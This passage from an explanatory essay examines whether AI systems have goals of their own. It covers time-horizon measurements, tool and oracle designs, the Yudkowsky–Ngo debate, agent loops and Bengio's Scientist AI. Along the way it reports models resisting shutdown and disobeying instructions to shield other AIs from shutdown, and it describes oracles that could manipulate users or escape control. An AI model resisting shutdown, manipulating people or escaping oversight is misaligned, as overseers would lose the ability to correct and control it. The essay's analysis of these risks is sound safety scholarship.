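| Map wrongly gives the toll road 11 minutes | Toll road | Bridge |
| Correct map, toll road worth an extra 3 minutes to the car | Toll road | Toll road |

Only a goal held across instructions influences the choice in the same direction both times. But if the car's preference for the toll road were worth only one extra minute of travel, the two-minute difference between the routes would hide it. A sophisticated system might also recognise the test and behave differently during it.

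A system's response to an unforeseen obstacle is less informative. A car that finds its way around a closed bridge looks the same whether it is following an instruction or a goal of its own. The response is more informative when the obstacle is the person who gave the instruction. In the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, a request to comply almost eliminated resistance in o3 and GPT-5, which looks like a goal that yields to an instruction. Grok 4's continued resistance is harder to interpret because it could also result from weighing two conflicting instructions badly.

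Another test is what a system does after it finishes a task. If its goal came only from the instruction, it should have nothing left to do. Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026) reports that MIT researchers let 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 explore a virtual island without a specific task. The agents began to invent challenges for themselves, which the researchers thought had the hallmarks of play. This is quite unlike the professor who sat in silence until his neurologist spoke. But an agent runs only while a scaffold keeps calling its model, and each call is a kind of prompt. A model that has learned from human writing may also produce what a person on an island would plausibly do next. To show a lasting goal, the agents would have to keep returning to the same challenge after the researchers gave them something else to do.

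Many human desires would also fail that last test. One commenter compared them to a pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, with no effort to keep it going forever. Another replied that the owner's wish for money or status lasts much longer than the business. Both commenters can be right, and a system might similarly have short-lived aims that serve a lasting one.

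### How long the tasks have become

The models of 2023 were poor at long tasks, and those of 2026 are much better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. The usual analysis assumes that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time, which gives a curve such as

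P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and β at 1, it would complete 90% of 80-minute tasks and 10% of 108-hour ones.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and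 colleagues, 2026), adds that they are also getting harder to measure.

The number of hours is uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would put the 12-hour figure between about 5 and 28 hours. Even 5 hours is far beyond what models could do in early 2025.

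A more serious problem for the argument about wanting is that the hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the model worked or how often it had to recover from a surprise. A task may take a person 12 hours because it involves reading a lot of code. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Human time is therefore an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI, and a worse guide to how many obstacles it involves.

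Some of the persistence also comes from the scaffold. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) explains how ordinary software can carry an agent through tasks lasting days or weeks by retrying failed calls and waiting for people to respond. That fits a forecast from the 2023 discussion that most real-world agency would come from scaffolds rather than the models themselves. But the article treats surviving a failure and doing the right thing as separate problems. Retrying a call does not detect whether the situation changed while the agent was waiting, and the model often still has to rethink the plan.

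### What the predictions of 2023 look like now

At least in software, being bad at long tasks can no longer explain language models' apparent lack of wanting. Soares's view implies that behaviourist wanting should have grown along with the horizons. In the weak sense it almost certainly has, since an agent that completes such tasks half the time must be getting past many obstacles. The results are also evidence against the view that language models would remain unable to do long tasks. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between Soares and Christiano, because both expected systems to become more capable.

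The person who made the forecast about scaffolds also predicted that AI would manage long tasks without a general tendency to pursue goals across situations. They gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop, and, if that happened, an 85% chance that systems as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. METR's tasks are mostly software-based, so they can't test a forecast about novels. The participants in the discussion also hadn't agreed how to measure "tool-like", an issue that another commenter called almost the whole disagreement.

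AI has begun to speed up its own development, though not yet by Christiano's factor of ten. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

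Soares could reply that the tasks that require wanting are still ahead. Models do worse where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of employees. These may be the tasks that present the most obstacles. But if wanting is always expected to appear with the next kind of task, no success so far can count against the theory, which was Christiano's complaint.

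Time horizons cannot show whether the models have goals of their own, because every task in the test comes with an instruction. In the formula for the two kinds of goal, the score reflects how well a model does on U, the instructed goal. A model with w at zero, and so no goal of its own, could have the same horizon as a model whose own goal doesn't interfere with the tasks. Telling them apart requires experiments that change the instruction and check what stays the same in the model's behavior, as some studies of trained models now do.

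Even a goal that stayed the same might not be the model's own in every sense. Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that today's AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people intended, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He does not think having such purposes requires being made of living matter, and he sees tiny hints that AI could move toward having them. This distinction may matter a great deal for what people owe to AI systems, but it matters less for whether people can stop one, because an agent that resists shutdown is no easier to switch off if its purpose was imposed.

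## Oracles and tools that receive their goal from outside

For more than fifty years, computers have run planners that take every goal from outside. One example is STRIPS, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote around 1970 for a robot called Shakey. A person gives the program a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and it returns a list of actions and stops. STRIPS has no H to weigh, so w is zero in the formula for the two kinds of goal. A planner can therefore lack goals of its own. Researchers disagree about whether such a planner would still work, and still be safe, on a problem as hard as curing cancer.

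### A planner with four states

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definition of a planning task:

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩.

S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the starting state, and G is the set of states that count as success. γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and it is undefined if a is impossible in s. A plan is *valid* if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the last action leads to a state in G.

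Suppose somebody is at home without their car keys and needs to get to the hospital. The program has three actions. Picking up the keys is possible only at home, and driving to the hospital or to the cinema is possible only from home and with the keys. From the starting state, the one possible action is to pick up the keys. From there the program tries the hospital, finds that this state is in G, and returns "pick up the keys, drive to the hospital". To plan a trip to the cinema, the user changes G and leaves everything else alone:

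| Goal | States examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the hospital | 3 | Pick up the keys, drive to the hospital |
| At the cinema | 4 | Pick up the keys, drive to the cinema |
| At the hospital, without the keys | 4 | No plan exists |

A*, a search algorithm that route planners often use, is similar. A new destination changes the estimate of the minutes remaining, but the program calculates it by the same rule.

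The example is clean because anyone can inspect every part that matters. Anyone can also replace the goal. A programmer wrote γ by hand, and it covers keys and buildings but not users, computers or off switches, so no plan can involve them. The programmer also wrote the stopping rule, which is to return the first valid plan or, if there are no states left to try, report that none exists.

Language models have no such guarantees. Unlike a program that has searched all four states, they can be wrong about whether a plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described 50 planning tasks to four models in ordinary prose and checked every plan against a formal version that the models could not see. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks, but the systems recognised unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was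 small and dated by 2026, so the best current models might do much better.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012, Karnofsky proposed building even very capable AI as a tool. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, programmers could build an AI that displays the scores and stops there, as Google Maps does. People could then inspect its reasoning, and could test a goal on the tool before giving that goal to an agent. Some critics worried that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why.

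Karnofsky contrasted his tool with the oracle other researchers pictured. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an AI that acts only by answering questions, and found that even this presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky complained that they assumed such a machine would be an agent trapped in a box, with a drive of its own. His tool would not need a box because it would have no drive.

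Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already discussed the design by email. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, was worried about AI, and Karnofsky sketched the tool for him in a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores that outcome against what the user asked for, and reports the action with the highest score.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied in 2012 that these few lines hide most of the difficulty. Nobody can list every possible action for a real problem, so the program needs some way to choose which ones to consider, and its answer will depend on that choice as well as on the goal. Reporting the answer is also harder than it looks. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence as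 a cure for cancer, biologists may have no way to check the claim.

Designers might then ask for answers that people can understand and will act on, but a program that chooses its explanations by how people react to them is again selecting outputs for their effects. Asked for the cheapest way to deal with an illness, it might answer that nothing can be done, because a patient who believes this will spend nothing on treatment.

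This objection is a good one against a tool that adapts its reports to the reader, but weaker against one that fills in a fixed form, such as the predicted results of a plan after a day, a month and a year, without estimating how the reader will respond. People often won't be able to tell from such a form why a plan should work. Karnofsky's tool can therefore avoid manipulating its users, but it may lose some of the transparency he hoped for.

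Eric Drexler later applied a similar idea to AI as a whole. He suggested that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task, resources and time, instead of one general agent. One service might design a drug and another might test the design. These bounds extend the idea of a hand-written stopping rule to systems too complex for people to program directly.

### Oracles that are rewarded for being right

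A programmer can write a route planner's rules directly, but an oracle that learns needs a score for its answers, and that score can reward it for influencing what happens next. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may word that answer so that it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who ask about future dangers usually want the opposite, a warning that leads someone to prevent the danger.

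Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give an example in which investors and customers react to an oracle's forecast of a company's profit. If the company would have made c without a forecast, and the oracle publishes a forecast of p, the profit is

0.7c + 0.6p.

A company that would otherwise have made 6 makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p if the oracle predicts p. If the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. The forecast is right only if the oracle predicts 10.5, and the company then makes 10.5 only because the oracle predicted it.

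Their solution is a *counterfactual oracle*. Once in a while, at random, the system hides the answer from everybody. An automatic process waits to see what happens, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Answers that people read earn nothing. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true result, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². Since nobody reads a hidden answer, it cannot influence F, and the best the oracle can do is to predict what would happen if it said nothing. For the company above, that is 6.

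Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting a world in which nobody had read them. The method is also limited to questions that the automatic process can settle. For example, an oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works, but only if somebody tries the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden.

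They also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. The list has to stay short. Even if five bits (32 possible answers) are safe, two oracles that each supply five bits of one longer answer can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

In both designs, Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as an agent that maximises its reward and would escape if doing so increased that reward. The designs remove its reason or its opportunity to manipulate people, but not its goal. Both also need the oracle to maximise only the reward for its current answer. If it also took later rewards into account, it could give a series of answers that were each harmless but together allowed it to escape. Bengio and colleagues instead aim to build a predictor that has no preferences about outcomes.

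### Dangerous plans from a planner that wants nothing

Even a planner with no stake in anything can produce a harmful plan. Suppose the person at home has lost their keys, and a programmer has added another action, "take the neighbour's car". The program returns "take the neighbour's car, drive to the hospital". It has no wish to steal, but G requires only reaching the hospital, and this is the shortest way there.

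Anybody would notice a harmful plan in a problem with a handful of states. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) reconstructs an argument by John Wentworth that people would have much more trouble noticing one if the problem were curing cancer. If all possible plans were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring resources, because of instrumental convergence. People care about so many things that most ways of acquiring resources conflict with at least one of them. The argument doesn't mention an agent, and it applies to any method that picks plans only because they work, since such a method will tend to pick from the harmful plans near the top.

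The obvious answer is that people can read the plans and reject the bad ones. Wentworth thought this relies on a picture in which an oracle offers a hundred plans and about half are reasonable. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on that fraction. Suppose a reviewer approves every acceptable plan and wrongly approves 1% of harmful ones. If half of the plans are acceptable, an approved plan is acceptable 99% of the time. If only one in a thousand is acceptable, that figure falls to

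0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

A reviewer who is very reliable by ordinary standards would then approve about ten harmful plans for each acceptable one.

Yudkowsky made a related argument in September 2021, in an online conversation with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic researcher. Ngo asked about a system that only writes its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would select those plans. If a superintelligent system designs a molecular machine, he said, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the design goes straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. He suggested imagining a time machine that produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. It would be extremely dangerous even though it has no mind or desires.

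Ngo described a planner that makes plans for situations it is not in. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he thought training might not produce it, and that someone could present its real situation to it as a hypothetical one. Ngo then asked whether developers could get a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal if it was enough to work out the manipulation.

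People could try to forbid the bad steps. Deleting "take the neighbour's car" from A solves the small problem completely. For a large problem, Yudkowsky thought the world was too complicated for this, and that a rulebook good enough to replace judgement would be unmanageably long.

Ngo gave his best reply a few months later, in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He proposed replacing "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster, through proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company, up to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure, but it is plainly wrong about chess, since existing programs beat grandmasters without taking over anything. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to explain where on this scale it begins to apply. One commenter guessed that danger depends mostly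 on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level.

Other commenters tried to show that harmful plans would appear early. One imagined an oracle whose best plan for beating a chess grandmaster is to ask about his trip to Madrid, which tells him that his affair has been discovered. Another suggested that the easiest way to own a ten-trillion-dollar company is to build a modest software firm and then cause hyperinflation. Ngo agreed that a more agentic system might win more reliably by such methods. But he was asking about the first system able to do a task well, and chess programs had become superhuman without using information about their opponents' private lives.

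Results since then fit the end of Ngo's scale where he expected safety. In his 2021 write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he starts by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had expected. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results that AI produced in 2026, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. These results don't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky had also said that a superhuman theorem-prover without much agency was plausible. He and Ngo disagreed about tasks like biological engineering, where a plan has to work in a world full of people.

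So a planner with no wants can recommend something terrible, and how often it would do so depends on the task and on how its designers narrow the search. Nobody has measured the fraction of acceptable plans for a problem like curing cancer. The argument gives a good reason not to assume the fraction is close to a half, but doesn't show that it is close to one in a thousand.

### A loop around the planner

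In 2011 Tallinn raised a problem that does not depend on bad plans. He wrote that someone can connect an oracle, however passive, to a trivial "master" program, such as one that repeatedly asks the oracle which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Ten years later, Yudkowsky told Ngo that a planner of this kind is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous.

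The loop really is short. For the trip to the hospital, it would be:

1. Find out the present state.
2. If it is in G, stop.
3. Ask the planner for a plan from here to G.
4. Carry out the first action, then go back to step 1.

If the bridge closes during the trip, the next pass through the loop shows the car stuck there, and the planner returns a route by the ring road, which the car takes. The planner is the same program that displayed routes on a phone, but the whole system now has behaviourist wanting. It stops at a sensible point only because somebody chose a goal that can be completed. Tallinn's program would keep running, because there would nearly always be a little more oxygen to remove.

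Karnofsky and Tallinn largely agreed about this. Karnofsky thought that adding the loop would probably be easy, and he was more worried about a person using the tool to gain power. He also noted that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they connect the car to it, and he said that doing this was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He was right that it was hard, but many reasonable people were tempted, and companies now sell rides in cars that plan and follow their own routes.

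A loop makes a planner persistent more easily than it makes it competent. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that a system able to act can always do at least as well as one that only writes plans, provided it has enough steps, because it can read the task, work out the whole plan internally and then carry it out. In their tests, however, the best success rate was 78% for written plans and 40% for agents. The agents mostly acted without first checking the state of the world, and one impossible action ended the attempt. Adding a critic or a memory of past failures to the basic loop did not help. These were not the strongest models of 2026, some of which complete tasks that take people many hours, but the result shows that a loop does not automatically turn a good planner into a good agent.

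Karnofsky had a sensible answer to those who expected someone to add the loop anyway. He argued that a programmer who hopes to gain power by letting a powerful system act is ignoring ordinary caution, and is unlikely to use a theory of agent safety. The right precaution is therefore security that stops people from launching such systems. On this view, the tool is still worth building, because turning it into an agent takes a deliberate act, which laws and security can make harder.

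That answer depends on people being able to see where the loop is. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* describes systems whose loop runs inside a single call. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but the system may have edited files, changed a database or contacted other services in between. The bill may be the user's only indication of how much work the system did. The paper uses the term *goal loss* for cases where an irreversible action makes the goal unreachable.

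Retrying doesn't protect a system from errors that ruin the task. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, fails harmlessly 9% of the time and ruins the task 1% of the time. The system can retry after a harmless failure, so its chance of eventually completing a step is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 98.9%. Over 50 steps, its chance of finishing the task falls to about 58%. A person who reads the answer at the end is too late to prevent the damage, so human approval works only if the system stops and asks before taking actions that can't be undone.

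### Why people let systems act

Stopping to ask a person slows a tool down. In 2011, Tallinn suggested that groups using powerful tools to compete would be under great pressure to cut the time those tools spend waiting for a person. Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but doubted it would matter much, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a tool to win before any long competition developed. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that users and markets would favour systems that act over systems that only advise.

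At the time, a program that only advised a human trader was already useless in share markets where fully automated rivals responded within milliseconds. Advice remained valuable in slower kinds of trading, where people working with software could still do better than software alone. Yudkowsky added that most software had always acted without human approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture without showing the driver a list of options.

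Waiting for approval also takes up a larger share of a task's time as AI gets faster. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a person takes 10 minutes to approve each one. If the AI needs 2 minutes per step, the task takes 20 hours, and approvals take up 83% of that. If the AI needs only 12 seconds per step, the task takes 17 hours, and approvals take up 98%. Without approvals, the faster AI would finish in 20 minutes. Genewein and colleagues make this point about the whole economy, arguing that as AI makes some mental work cheap, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too.

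By 2026 developers had largely done what Branwen expected, at least in software. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write that developers increasingly deploy language models as the core of agents. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that used AI to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 35 working weeks to approve the translated program. These projects are showpieces, so they are poor evidence of how much AI use is agentic, and many people still use chatbots much like oracles. But the projects show that approving every step is no longer practical for some valuable work.

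The economic argument is about what people will build, not what is possible, and it is stronger for some tasks than for others. Speed matters most where mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect, as is often true of code that comes with tests. Someone choosing a cancer treatment can wait a day for a doctor to read the recommendation. People can also approve a whole plan, or only the steps that cannot be undone. Karnofsky similarly suggested that a tool for collecting data could begin by asking about every step, and people could drop particular checks once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. This would preserve some of a tool's safety, but there would be fewer checks over time, and competitors who dropped them sooner would have an advantage.

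### How far the planner resembles the patient

Like the professor who sat in silence until his neurologist spoke, a planner that waits for a goal can solve a problem that somebody else sets but doesn't look for the next one. In both cases, good answers on a test are weak evidence of what would happen if nobody asked.

A* resembles these patients only until the task begins. The patients have trouble both starting and continuing, and the salesman who had two strokes stopped as soon as the encouragement did. Once A* is given a destination, it starts searching and continues without encouragement until it finds a route or runs out of roads to search.

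The patients and the planner are also passive for different reasons. An injury made the woman so passive that she stayed lying in the sun after her umbrella's shadow had moved, despite the heat and pain. The planner is passive because nobody has connected it to anything. A programmer can make it active in an afternoon with a four-line loop, but no comparable loop has enabled a patient to run their own life. Patients are therefore a misleading guide to how stable a machine's passivity would be.

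Patients also have values, formed over a lifetime, that affect how they respond to requests. The teacher who felt little about his nephew's death still judged it tragic, and a patient asked to help with a murder might well object. A classical planner has only its goal, G. If its actions allow it, it will plan the murder just as it would plan the trip to the hospital, so a planner without wants depends entirely on the people who give it goals.

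Language models differ from both the planner and the patient. Like the planner, a model does nothing until a person or program calls it. Like the patient, it has absorbed a great deal about what people value, and it may refuse a request. But no one wrote its world-model by hand, and its goal isn't stored in a separate place where anyone can read it. The instruction is text, which the model interprets using what it learned in training. Training may also have left it with goals that aren't in any instruction. If so, they would influence its answers whenever someone called it, even though it was inactive between calls.

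## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Language models learn to write as people do, and people often write to persuade, sell or flatter. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks that models trained this way pick up human goals as well as human knowledge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned models that had disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. Doing so had no obvious benefit for the models, but a person might do the same for others like them.

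Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, wants to build a predictor that learns about goals without adopting any. It calls the design Scientist AI, after an idealised theorist who only wants to know what is true. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio began with the idea of "pure scientists" that develop theories but never act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with twelve others, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and the range of actions available to a system. Scientist AI is meant to have a great deal of intelligence and very little goal-directedness.

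In the 2025 paper, even a forecaster counts as having a preference if its training gives some outcomes more weight than others. Suppose the bridge to the hospital is closed on 30% of mornings. A forecaster trained in the standard way does best by giving a probability of 30%. If its trainers count every closed morning twice, it does best by giving 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. The difference of about 16 percentage points comes from the trainers' choice to treat closures as more important.

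### From a forum post to an answer

The first stage of the design, *contextualization*, rewrites the training text. Suppose somebody posts on a forum that a bridge is closed. An ordinary language model would train on the sentence itself, whereas the Scientist AI would train on a record that a particular user wrote it on that forum at 8:05. That record is true even if the bridge is open. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a *communication act*, and most text becomes one. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements enter the training data as facts, with a different syntax. The paper specifies what this stage must achieve but gives no algorithm.

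The second stage trains the predictor, which returns the probability Q(y | x) of a statement y given a context x. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and all the records. Training minimises a score, J, that is zero only when the predictor matches this target on every question.

Suppose the bridge closes on 5% of mornings, and somebody posts about a closure on 60% of the mornings when it is closed and 2% of those when it is open. After one post, the probability that the bridge is closed is

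(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 61%.

A second, independent post would raise this to about 98%, but if the second person only copied the first, the probability should stay at 61%. The predictor therefore has to infer why people write what they do. Similarly, many posts claiming that the Earth is flat should inform its predictions about the people who post them.

An *explainer* generates unobserved statements that could account for the records. When somebody has made a claim, these must include the claim itself, so that the predictor gives a probability for "the bridge is closed" as well as for "somebody wrote that the bridge is closed". The explainer also generates reasons relevant to a user's question. If someone asks whether a driver will reach the hospital by nine, one reason might be whether the bridge is closed. If the bridge has a 61% chance of being closed, and the driver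 has a 20% chance of arriving on time with it closed and a 90% chance with it open, the answer is 0.61 × 0.2 + 0.39 × 0.9, or about 47%. Most questions involve too many possibilities to list, so the system averages over a few sampled sets of reasons.

Finally, a scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It includes a *guardrail*, which asks the same predictor how likely a specified harm H is if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't. The guardrail withholds the answer if

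logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)) and people choose the threshold α. If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70, and a guardrail with α at 0.5 would withhold it. It would also withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million, because for small risks the rule measures proportional change. The rule assumes that giving no answer is the safe choice, which may be false for someone trying to reach a hospital.

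### Predicting agents without becoming one

Suppose the training text includes a story in which an AI lies to avoid being shut down. An ordinary language model learns to continue stories like this, and may continue one when it is supposed to help a user. The Scientist AI would learn that an author wrote the story and learn what might explain it. It could then predict that a certain kind of agent would lie in a certain situation, and report this as a fact about the agent.

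However, a good enough prediction of an agent can be as useful as the agent. Somebody could ask what an expert chemist would do next to make an illegal drug, and follow the answer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues therefore suggest in *The Scientist AI* that public users should be able to ask only about facts, not about what agents would do. This would reduce misuse but also rule out many legitimate questions, since much of economics and medicine is about what people will do.

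In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter doubted that the distinction between predictors and agents is very meaningful. They said they could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become an agent as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it pursued a goal, even a rock with the "goal" of rolling downhill.

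These are good objections to any attempt to define an agent by its outputs alone, but they are weaker against the 2026 version of the proposal, which focuses on how training selects the predictor. If training never favours a forecast because of what happens when people read it, the predictor has not been directly trained to influence people, whatever an observer calls its outputs. The chess example still shows that a predictor can be turned into part of an agent with little work.

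### Which feedback training may use

Training is *consequence-invariant* if the effects of deploying a model's outputs never influence which model is selected. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the training score, to the rule for updating the network and to the choice among saved versions of it. None of them may reward or penalise a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. For a traffic forecaster, the rule works out as follows:

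| Use of feedback | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Penalising forecasts that fit past traffic records badly | Yes |
| Training it to predict how a published forecast would affect traffic | Yes |
| Rewarding it when drivers like or follow its forecasts | No |
| Keeping the saved version whose published forecasts proved most accurate | No |
| Adding new traffic records to the data for a later training run | Yes |
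| Withholding a forecast that would cause accidents | Yes, in the scaffold |

Selection for accuracy after deployment is forbidden because a forecaster can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict, for example by frightening drivers off the bridge every morning. Reinforcement learning that rewards good results in the world is also forbidden.

People could easily bring back the forbidden feedback without changing the code. Suppose a company releases a predictor, finds that customers dislike it, changes the settings and trains another. If the company repeats this until customers are happy, it has selected a predictor for its effect on customers. The rule therefore has to cover the developers' decisions as well as the training program.

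The formal definition is based on symmetry. Let σ be a way of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. Training must be as likely to turn predictor Q into Q′ as to turn the rearranged predictor σQ into σQ′:

ν(σQ′ | σQ) = ν(Q′ | Q),

where ν gives the probability of each update. A training process that preferred one future to an equally probable alternative would break this symmetry.

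Bengio and colleagues use a marker that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to published forecasts, to illustrate what the symmetry would mean for a finished predictor. If left and right are mirror images, a symmetric predictor that pushes the marker right at +3 must push it equally hard to the left at −3. A predictor that steers the marker toward +5 would push right in both places, which breaks the symmetry. But a predictor that steers it toward zero would keep the symmetry, because zero is its own mirror image. How well the symmetry protects against steering therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse. The property is also hard to test from outside, and exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain-language rule is still an open question.

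### A thousand times one in a billion

Even with this rule, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would increase the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem states that, at any step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms depend on sorting all possible predictors into bands with similar scores on J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most their product, one in a million.

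By definition, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average of these fractions, so it can't be higher either, which proves the theorem. But the theorem doesn't establish how large C_bad and R_shell are. If training could multiply the dangerous fraction by a billion, the limit in the example would be 1 and would give no protection.

The argument that R_shell is small rests on the premise that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

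The paper presents this figure only as an illustration and does not assume that errors are independent. Errors in a neural network are often far from independent, because the same weights produce every answer. A predictor that had learned that flattery is harmless might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake. If 1% of predictors had learned this, 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a mistake would be dangerous but argue that it should be rare. This is the weakest step in their argument, because many predictors could share the same mistake.

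C_bad might be small because nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them indirectly, if something that helps a network predict well also tends to make it dangerous. The paper proposes checking whether features such as the size of the training updates reveal which predictors are dangerous.

Nobody has measured either number, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. To be 95% confident that the dangerous fraction of a band is at most one in a billion, researchers would have to randomly sample about three billion predictors from it and find no dangerous ones. Networks with random weights almost never predict well, so it would be very hard to find examples in the bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics, but note that such tests can only refute a claim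 that R_shell is small, not prove it.

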